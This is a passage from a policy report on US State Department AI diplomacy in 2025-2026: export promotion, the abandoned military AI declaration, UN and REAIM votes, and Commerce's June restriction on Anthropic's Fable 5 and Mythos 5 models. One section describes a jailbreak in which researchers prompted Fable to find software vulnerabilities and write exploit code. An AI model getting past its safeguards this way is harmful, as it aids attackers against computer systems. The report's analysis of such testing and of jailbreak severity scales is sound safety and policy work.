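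A law could combine AI safety rules with market barriers in the same way. Suppose Malaysia required anyone selling AI to hospitals to report dangerous errors and to keep the system's logs on a server in Malaysia, where inspectors could read them. The reporting duty would reduce harm and apply equally to American, Chinese and Malaysian companies. The server requirement would be data localisation, and the February cable would give the American embassy a reason to oppose it. A careful diplomat might propose that inspectors get remote access to logs held elsewhere, rather than lobby against the whole bill, but a less careful one might do the latter, especially if an American company had complained about the reporting duty too.

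### Whether opposing barriers commits State to opposing safety rules

State can oppose data localisation without opposing safety rules, because free movement of data is compatible with strict testing of models. A common test that many countries accepted would even help exporters. As news organisations have described them, the four directives concern data, cloud services, online content and fears of a shutdown, and none tells diplomats to fight a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

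Helberg has also left some room for cooperation. In early June he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which he called "real-world harms," according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He said the administration had not yet decided what to do. An agreement on AI-assisted attacks on power stations would be a modest form of restraint diplomacy and wouldn't conflict with the February cable. Helberg's examples didn't include AI that escapes its developers' control.

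In practice, though, the United States has opposed both kinds of measure. Its vote on the UN panel is the most useful evidence of why, because the panel neither reduces American companies' sales nor regulates their products. If Washington opposed only market barriers, it could have ignored the panel or sent good scientists to it. Lovelace said that AI would determine "economic and strategic competition", so commerce was part of the reasoning, but a general dislike of international governance explains the vote better than concern for any particular export.

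The timing supports this. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) traced the American position to a February 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity". Trump made State responsible for AI exports five months after Vance's speech.

Export promotion may still make the opposition more thorough. An economic officer in Kuala Lumpur now has talking points defending the CLOUD Act and a deadline for using them, but apparently no comparable instruction to support safety testing. State could encourage other governments to set up arrangements like the one in the order Trump signed on 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before releasing them. Executive Order 14320 would allow this, since one of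 its aims is to spread American "governance models".

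## The American retreat from military AI norms

American opposition to UN work on AI extends to military uses, which is more surprising because the State Department led one of the main international efforts to set norms for armed forces that use AI until 2025. Norms are shared expectations about how governments should behave, whether or not a law requires it. The effort stopped after Trump returned to office, and the United States then voted against a UN resolution much like one it had sponsored a year earlier.

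### What State built

State presented the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept offers best practices for international military use of AI*. It did so in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a Dutch initiative that brings together officials, companies, academics and campaigners. In the February version, State called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it left this out of the final text, which it published in November 2023.

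Support grew quickly, and by November 47 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, from the Pentagon's news service. The count reached 51, including the United States, in January 2024 and 54 in March. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said he was proud that the list was "not just the usual suspects" (DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024)).

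The November text has ten measures. One is simply that armed forces should adopt the principles and follow them. Three working groups later took on the other nine:

| Working group | Led by | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses; test it rigorously throughout its life; build in safeguards, such as a way to switch it off |
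| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Take appropriate care; let defence staff audit the design and data; train the people who use a system or approve its use |
| Oversight | Austria | Take steps such as legal reviews; have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses; minimise unintended bias |

Suppose a navy buys software that picks out hostile boats in video from a drone. Under the declaration, the navy should decide in advance whether the software may also pick out fishing boats or people, and test it in fog and at night. Officers should learn how often it makes mistakes, so they don't accept its answers too readily, and someone should be able to turn it off. If the software keeps learning from new video, the navy should keep checking that updates haven't weakened a safety feature. But the declaration wouldn't prevent the navy from using the software, or even from letting it choose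 targets.

The endorsing states also made six promises using the word "will", which is firmer than the "should" of the ten measures. According to AGORA's copy of the text, these include promises to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, continue discussions among themselves and encourage other countries to join. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and nobody is assigned to check.

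State hosted the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech on the first day, and Madeline Mortelmans of the Pentagon gave the main speech on the second. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the principles into practice, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

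Much of the content came from the Pentagon. One of its officials took the delegates through an online toolkit for responsible AI, and the agenda drew on ethics principles that the Pentagon had adopted in Trump's first term. According to Stewart, quoted in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), governments needed their own forum to discuss their difficulties privately, because REAIM included activists and the UN included every country and every issue.

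The declaration is probably the best recent example of State approaching AI as an arms-control agency, though it asked little of its endorsers and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. Arms-control diplomats ran the forum and drew on the military's experience. State wanted the plenary to be the first of an indefinite series of annual conferences, each with a different host, with workshops and wargames in between (Breaking Defense's *40 plus countries convening next week to thrash out responsible AI* (2024)). The working groups had a year to prepare for the second conference.

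### Halted, but apparently not withdrawn

The second conference doesn't appear to have taken place. The process "stopped" when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The month is unclear, so the work may have ended before Trump signed Executive Order 14320 in July.

The United States seems to remain an endorser of the declaration, though it no longer works on it. The declaration has no procedure for leaving, so a government that wanted to leave would presumably just announce it, and the United States is not known to have done so.

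Because the declaration isn't binding, the lack of a formal withdrawal makes no legal difference, but it could matter in practice. A future administration could call another plenary without having to collect 54 endorsements again. In the meantime, other governments can still hold the United States to the text, including the promise to continue discussions, a promise Washington is hardly keeping. Abandoning the process also attracts less attention than formally withdrawing. The State Department never had to explain this decision in public, whereas it did have to explain its votes at the UN.

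The Pentagon, State's partner in the work, has also changed its approach. Just Security reports that its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, proposes replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and accepts "any lawful use" of AI. The Political Declaration also requires lawful use, but most of its measures go beyond the law, which doesn't necessarily prohibit a commander from relying on a badly tested system. The Pentagon may well keep testing its systems carefully for its own reasons, but it has less to offer in talks about norms.

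### The 2025 votes at the UN

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a draft resolution on military AI at the General Assembly. The United States co-sponsored it (United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, 2024). The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft with only Russia and North Korea voting against it (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

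The two countries proposed a follow-up in 2025. This time the United States voted against it, in committee on 6 November and in the full Assembly on 1 December. It also opposed two related resolutions, one on AI in nuclear weapons command systems and one on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2025 figures below are from the full Assembly's votes, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

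| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 (First Committee) | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The main addition to the military AI resolution was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch representative said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint" and wanted to proceed step by step. Based on estimates the committee's secretary read out, the meeting would cost about $77,600 (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)).

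In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with central control over "a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called itself the "gold standard" for using AI and pointed out that its military was the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. The State Department's forum had drawn on those principles.

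It was reasonable to worry about where the three days of talks might lead, even though the talks themselves couldn't control any country's military. Just Security, which supports the REAIM process, expected the Geneva meeting to prepare the way for a formal UN working group. The statement makes a weaker case for opposing the whole text. In the committee, the American representative also objected to including international human rights law. India had the same objection, so it abstained on the two paragraphs concerned but voted for the resolution, as the United States could have done.

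Russia also voted no, for nearly the opposite reason. Its representative complained that the resolution exaggerated the risks of military AI and promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. The United States had done more than almost anyone to spread the idea of responsible use. It now voted with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi against almost all of its allies.

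The reversal on military AI is good evidence of a change in American policy, because the two texts were very similar. The nuclear vote is much weaker evidence, because a different American president might have cast the same vote. France and the United Kingdom also voted against that resolution, which Mexico had introduced and which demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

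Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote to Trump's call for "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives' complaints about international controls. That may be right, but in its explanation the delegation put more weight on sovereignty and soldiers than on business, which came up only in the phrase about innovation.

### The summit in A Coruña

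The American delegation had ended its explanation by welcoming talks on military AI "outside the UN". Three months later, on 4 and 5 February 2026, Spain held the third REAIM summit in A Coruña. REAIM is outside the UN, and its documents aren't binding. The United States sent a smaller delegation than it had to the previous summit and didn't endorse the result.

That result, *Pathways to Action*, sets out 20 principles. They cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States would also share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Most of this is similar to the Political Declaration. The objection to UN control can't explain why Washington rejected *Pathways to Action* or stopped its own process, because both were outside the UN.

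Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the text that day. The number had risen to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's later list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45. More than 60 countries had endorsed the text from the 2024 Seoul summit, and more than 50 had endorsed the one from The Hague.

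*Pathways to Action* is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both supported the 2023 document. The United States also supported the Seoul document, but China did not, mainly because of the wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Some of the other countries missing from Spain's list may have been reacting to Washington. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. The summit took place a few weeks after Trump alarmed Europeans by talking of annexing Greenland. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, aren't on the list. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine are, and they have at least as much reason to worry about Russia.

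There were other reasons too. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS thinks the effort lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government would accept limits, but not while its adversaries have none. That problem would exist under any US president, though it gets worse when the two leading AI powers stay out.

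Five of Pax Silica's seven founding signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) endorsed the A Coruña text, while Israel and the United States did not. Members of the coalition had also supported the UN's scientific panel, so membership didn't prevent countries from backing either effort.

### Geneva in June and the autumn of 2026

The informal meeting that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the United States did not attend, but much of the discussion was about technology like its own, such as the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran that spring. Many participants warned that such tools leave less time for human judgement and could lead to unintended escalation.

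Proposals at the meeting ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and most others agreed mainly on continuing the talks. South Korea's ambassador suggested that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do next. The UN's disarmament office had to send the First Committee a factual summary of the meeting (UNODA).

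In October, 163 states supported a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A UN committee's vote the year before was 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots), so American opposition in 2025 doesn't seem to have reduced support. The UN's work on civilian AI was more divisive. In November, a committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

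The talks with the best chance of producing binding rules were about autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on new rules.

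Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". The majority kept making concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 neither was in the text.

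The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favorably (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to both Russia and the United States, as does Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for legal rules. But in Løvold's account of the last night, the specific objections came from Russia, while the United States had mostly helped to weaken the text before then. The ABC News report also describes the obstruction as largely Russian. Russia could have blocked the negotiations alone and probably would have.

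American resistance to a treaty isn't new either. In 2024 the Biden administration also wanted some freedom to develop autonomous weapons, as did China, Russia and many US allies. But Biden's diplomats could call a treaty premature and invite governments to join the Political Declaration and its working groups in the meantime. An American diplomat in Geneva in November 2026 had no active American process to offer instead.

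### The restraint that remained

China and the United States made one specific commitment about AI and weapons before Trump returned to office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a report by student researchers, describes this as an agreement on prohibiting AI control of autonomous weapons. That description is far too broad, because the statement covered only nuclear weapons. The statement didn't define human control or give either side a way to verify the other's compliance.

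The two presidents made the statement, but officials had done preparatory work. In May 2024, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI risk. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. No second round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

China agreed to the Lima statement only two months after refusing to endorse similar wording in Seoul. This suggests that a government may accept something in a private negotiation with its main rival that it won't accept in a document written by dozens of other governments. Who gets the credit may also matter. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have disowned the statement, but it isn't clear that it has built on it either, and in 2025 it voted against a UN resolution calling for much the same thing.

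In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He hoped that the UN could play a constructive part. Kratsios, who rejected global AI governance the same week, was opposing limits on AI, so his position was compatible with Trump's plan to use AI to enforce limits on biological weapons.

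DiNanno's arms-control staff at State are partly responsible for following up, and it is unclear how far the work has progressed since his promise to the Senate in March 2026. The idea deserves serious attention because the convention has had no means of verification since it took effect in 1975. The United States helped keep it that way in 2001 by rejecting a draft protocol on inspections, partly because it feared they would expose its companies' trade secrets.

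An AI system could search scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But a laboratory making vaccines may buy much the same equipment as one making weapons. Someone would probably still have to visit to tell them apart, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so. Other governments would also have to trust the system. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on software that Americans built and trained, unless Russian experts can examine how the software produced its result. Working out who may see the data and who decides whether a breach has occurred would be good practice for verifying an agreement on AI itself.

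Contacts with China on AI risk in 2026 have depended mostly on Trump and Xi. It is not clear that their November meeting in Shenzhen produced anything on AI risk as specific as the sentence from Lima. Talks between presidents can move faster than a plenary of 60 countries, but officials have to turn the resulting agreements into definitions and procedures, and State has lost some of the people who used to do that.

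### Whether middle powers can carry on

Horowitz, who promoted the Political Declaration at the Pentagon, now thinks other countries should take over. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written just after A Coruña, he and Kahn argue that middle powers should push REAIM forward without worrying much about how far the United States and China take part, and that waiting for Washington to settle on a new approach "would be a mistake". Their middle powers are countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which have real influence but can't dominate. These countries created REAIM and have hosted every summit.

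One proposal is for REAIM to take over some of the practical work that the Political Declaration used to do, especially helping armed forces with little AI experience. A small navy that wants to test a targeting system properly needs methods and advice. It can get these from the Dutch or the South Koreans, and great-power signatures wouldn't improve the tests.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that international talks tend to emphasise risks and constraints, while armed forces are already using AI and mostly want to know how to use it safely and effectively. If this continues, they expect diplomats to write rules that don't fit the technology, and each country to deploy AI under its own patchy policies, or none, with no chance to learn from the others' mistakes.

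The June 2026 meeting in Geneva supports part of this warning, since some participants discussed a ban on AI in targeting a few months after the United States had used it against Iran. But a gap between proposed limits and current practice doesn't prove that the limits are wrong. Campaigners would reply that armed forces are moving too fast and that rules exist to slow them down. The absence of the United States also widens the gap, because Pentagon officials were not there to explain what they had tried, as they had been in 2024.

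Just Security is less hopeful about what middle powers can achieve, because no major military power is now strongly engaged in REAIM and much of the world's AI comes from the United States. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit, since the third ended without an announced host for the next one. Hiebert's more modest hope, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, is that middle powers could write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the great powers see its value, perhaps after an accident.

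Some of State's abandoned work would be easy to revive. Canada, Portugal and Austria led the working groups on accountability and oversight. All three have endorsed *Pathways to Action*, and they could reconvene those groups without American permission. The assurance group would be harder to revive, because the United States took it on because of American technical experience, and Bahrain, the other leader, isn't on Spain's list of 45 countries.

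## The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models and State's reassurance of allies

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without first obtaining a licence. The restriction came three days before governments met in Geneva to discuss military AI without the United States. Anthropic responded to it by switching both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days later, but by then foreign politicians were asking whether they could safely depend on American AI, and the State Department had to answer them.

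### The testing order of 2 June

Ten days before the restriction, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer would first ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide using classified tests of how well the model can hack. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

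The tests cover hacking, not biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. The order also states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

An earlier draft had a longer testing window. According to PBS, Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared a longer window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing.

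State could have advised on the allies' testing, but the order doesn't name the department. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the framework in consultation with Commerce and several White House officials. State could take part only as one of the "other agencies" that those three coordinate with when appropriate.

### Whom the restriction covered

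On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, because the agencies were only ten days into the 60 they had to set it up.

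Reports differ on whom the letter covered. Reuters later wrote of "non-US residents", but Lutnick's letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a suspension of access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's foreign employees.

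The legal term, "foreign person", is a little narrower than Anthropic's. It excludes lawful residents as well as citizens, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Canadian with permanent residence in Seattle could in principle have kept using Fable, but a Canadian tourist there could not. An American working in Paris also seems to have needed a licence, since Paris is a foreign destination.

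Anthropic could have applied for licences. But it had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That is a good reason to keep Fable from the Chinese army, but it justifies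 keeping the model from a British hospital only if nobody can reliably tell the two users apart.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a foreigner type questions into a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the model. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The control on model weights in Biden's Diffusion Framework might have given Commerce firmer ground, but the Trump administration had abandoned it and had to improvise.

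### Why Commerce acted and what it got

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a worldwide restriction looks disproportionate, though Commerce may have had evidence that it hasn't published.

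Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it wouldn't accept the Pentagon's demand to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to the journalist Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the June restriction was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". He was baffled that a government in favour of exporting advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's marketing, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

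The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, so a grudge against Anthropic can't fully explain the restrictions on its models. OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos to return to "certain trusted partners". Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances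 changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

The letter worked quickly as a restraint. In under three weeks, Commerce got firmer promises from Anthropic than the voluntary order required of anyone. But the promises bound only one company, and no foreign government had agreed to anything.

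The episode led Anthropic to begin working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hoped that this work and its cooperation with the government might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination". Negotiators could use a similar scale to define what counts as a breach of an agreement on dangerous AI.

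### Who made the decision

Commerce imposed the restriction, apparently without needing State's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and that the rules didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. State would therefore have had a say in an application from Anthropic to serve a German bank, but not in the decision to require a licence.

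Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether Commerce followed the interagency process the law sets out for controls on emerging technology. In the same letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked who in the administration could restore access. Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce thought it could skip the process.

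His account does not rule out informal consultation. If Rubio was already acting national security adviser in June, he may have heard about the restriction in that role even if nobody asked his diplomats. But Anthropic's list of the agencies it worked with on the approach behind the 2 June order does not include State. It includes the Treasury, Commerce, two White House offices and national security agencies.

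Diplomats might have improved the restriction without blocking it. They could have asked for a day's warning for allied governments, or an exemption for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Commerce had the legal power to act alone, but State had to deal with most of the foreign consequences.

### What Rubio told diplomats in July

On 16 July, State sent diplomats around the world a cable with talking points to counter the idea that Washington has a "kill switch" for American technology. The cable did not mention Anthropic, the June restriction or Trump's order, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026).

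Diplomats were to reply briefly that "pausing narrow uses or requiring a 30-day testing window" for a powerful new technology is not a kill switch, that the government has no "magic button", and that the whole story is exaggerated. They were also to oppose digital sovereignty, as Rubio's other cables had instructed, and recommend American AI as the best available. If a government wanted to develop its own AI from scratch, they were to call this a waste of time and resources and say that American companies could build it a large, independent AI infrastructure instead ("They build it. It's yours.").

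The line about testing and pauses misdescribes both measures. Companies take part in the 30-day testing voluntarily, so "requiring" makes Trump's order sound stricter than it is. "Pausing narrow uses" makes the June restriction sound much milder than it was. A pause on narrow uses might have blocked Fable from searching for software flaws but still allowed people to translate contracts with it. Lutnick's letter covered every use of both models in every foreign country, and in practice Americans lost access too.

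Rubio's claim about the magic button was more defensible, because Lutnick could not switch Fable off himself. He relied on a disputed reading of export law and on Anthropic's decision to comply, and on 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the restriction in court. But the distinction would matter little to a customer in Lyon who lost access overnight. Kessler also weakened the reassurance that same month by telling Congress that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", the same power that State was telling foreigners not to worry about.

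The promise "It's yours" is much less true of a model like Fable than of a data centre, because customers reach the model through Anthropic or an American cloud company. A country could own its data centre outright and still lose access to the model. State could reassure buyers more convincingly by recommending open-weight models, since a buyer who holds a copy can keep running it whatever Washington decides. But then Washington could not withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. An AI safety advocate may want the United States to have something like a kill switch for that case, and would prefer diplomats to defend it openly.

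The cable did give such advocates an argument, because it put American diplomats in the position of defending pre-release testing as reasonable for a government to do, although it apparently didn't ask them to recommend testing to anyone else. A British official could reply that 30 days of testing in London shouldn't threaten American exports if the same period of testing in Washington doesn't threaten British sovereignty.

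### How allies reacted

Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, concluded from the episode that the United States had "a real ‘kill-switch’ over essential technologies" and was more than willing to use it. Aura Salla, from the parliament's largest political group, said that Europe could not keep building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Technology executives in Asia promoted their own products as alternatives. European lawmakers had been calling for digital independence before June, so the restriction probably strengthened existing demands more than it created new ones.

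Governments reacted less strongly, at least in public. On 25 June, with both models still switched off, 35 of them signed State's statement on AI opportunity, and the European Commission joined Pax Silica the same week. The restriction evidently didn't deter them, although neither document obliged them to buy anything. The damage is more likely to appear in slower decisions, such as whether a ministry chooses an American model for its tax records or how strictly the EU writes its new cloud law.

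Edward Fishman, who directs a centre for geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Reuters that he sympathised with the original safety concerns because the models can make complex hacking much easier, but he thought State would have difficulty persuading allies. The administration has regularly used tariffs and sanctions against allies and rivals, so Europeans fear that if their businesses become "ultra reliant" on American models, Washington will use that dependence as an economic weapon.

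If Fishman is right, the main problem was the administration's record, and a more predictable government could have withdrawn a dangerous model for two weeks and explained itself afterwards. Clear criteria would also have helped, but Commerce didn't publish any, so a foreign buyer can't judge whether it will lose access after the next jailbreak.

This is the reverse of the credibility problem in crowding out. In June a restriction made State's sales pitch less believable, and State responded by playing the restriction down. Its duty to promote exports now gives it a reason to argue against the next restriction, even one that its arms-control officials might support.

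### The accord, the task force and the auditors

The White House took on more of this work in the autumn. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

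Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a first deadline of 31 December for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

State doesn't lead any of this and has no publicly known role in it, though its officials may sit on the task force. That is understandable, because these are arrangements between the American government and American companies. But an outside auditor's records would be a start on verifying any agreement with China to limit certain models. State could also recommend the audits to allies. If the audits turn out to be rigorous, that would be a better answer to Grudler and Salla than denying that a kill switch exists.

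### Trump's remarks in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, then quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "any form of globalist regulation".

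The difference matters to a diplomat because opposition to "robust" regulation would extend to strict national laws, including any that Congress might pass. Opposition to "globalist" regulation would be closer to what Kratsios had said about the UN and would leave other countries freer to make their own rules. In both versions, Trump added that the United States wouldn't allow "anything to control and stifle SI", which is broad enough to discourage an American official from proposing a treaty. Commerce still introduced its new licence requirements for AI chips the same week.

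Xi used the talks in Shenzhen to call for cooperation on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gave up little by making the appeal, and China had declined to endorse the last two REAIM texts. Still, the United States and China share some worries. Hürriyet Daily News lists attacks on infrastructure, the use of AI to build biological weapons, and AI agents that get out of control.

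Arms-control officials would normally test an offer like Xi's by asking for details, such as which incidents Chinese companies would report and who could check. Trump didn't forbid State to ask in his remarks, but officials would need his support to act on a serious Chinese answer.

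## Nuclear exports and arms sales: earlier attempts to promote and restrain together

The State Department helped sell dangerous technologies and negotiated limits on them long before Trump asked it to promote AI. Congress eventually made the buyer's promises a legal condition of nuclear power sales. President Jimmy Carter relied mainly on instructions to officials to limit sales of conventional weapons, and President Ronald Reagan replaced those instructions four years later.

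### Atoms for Peace and India's 1974 test

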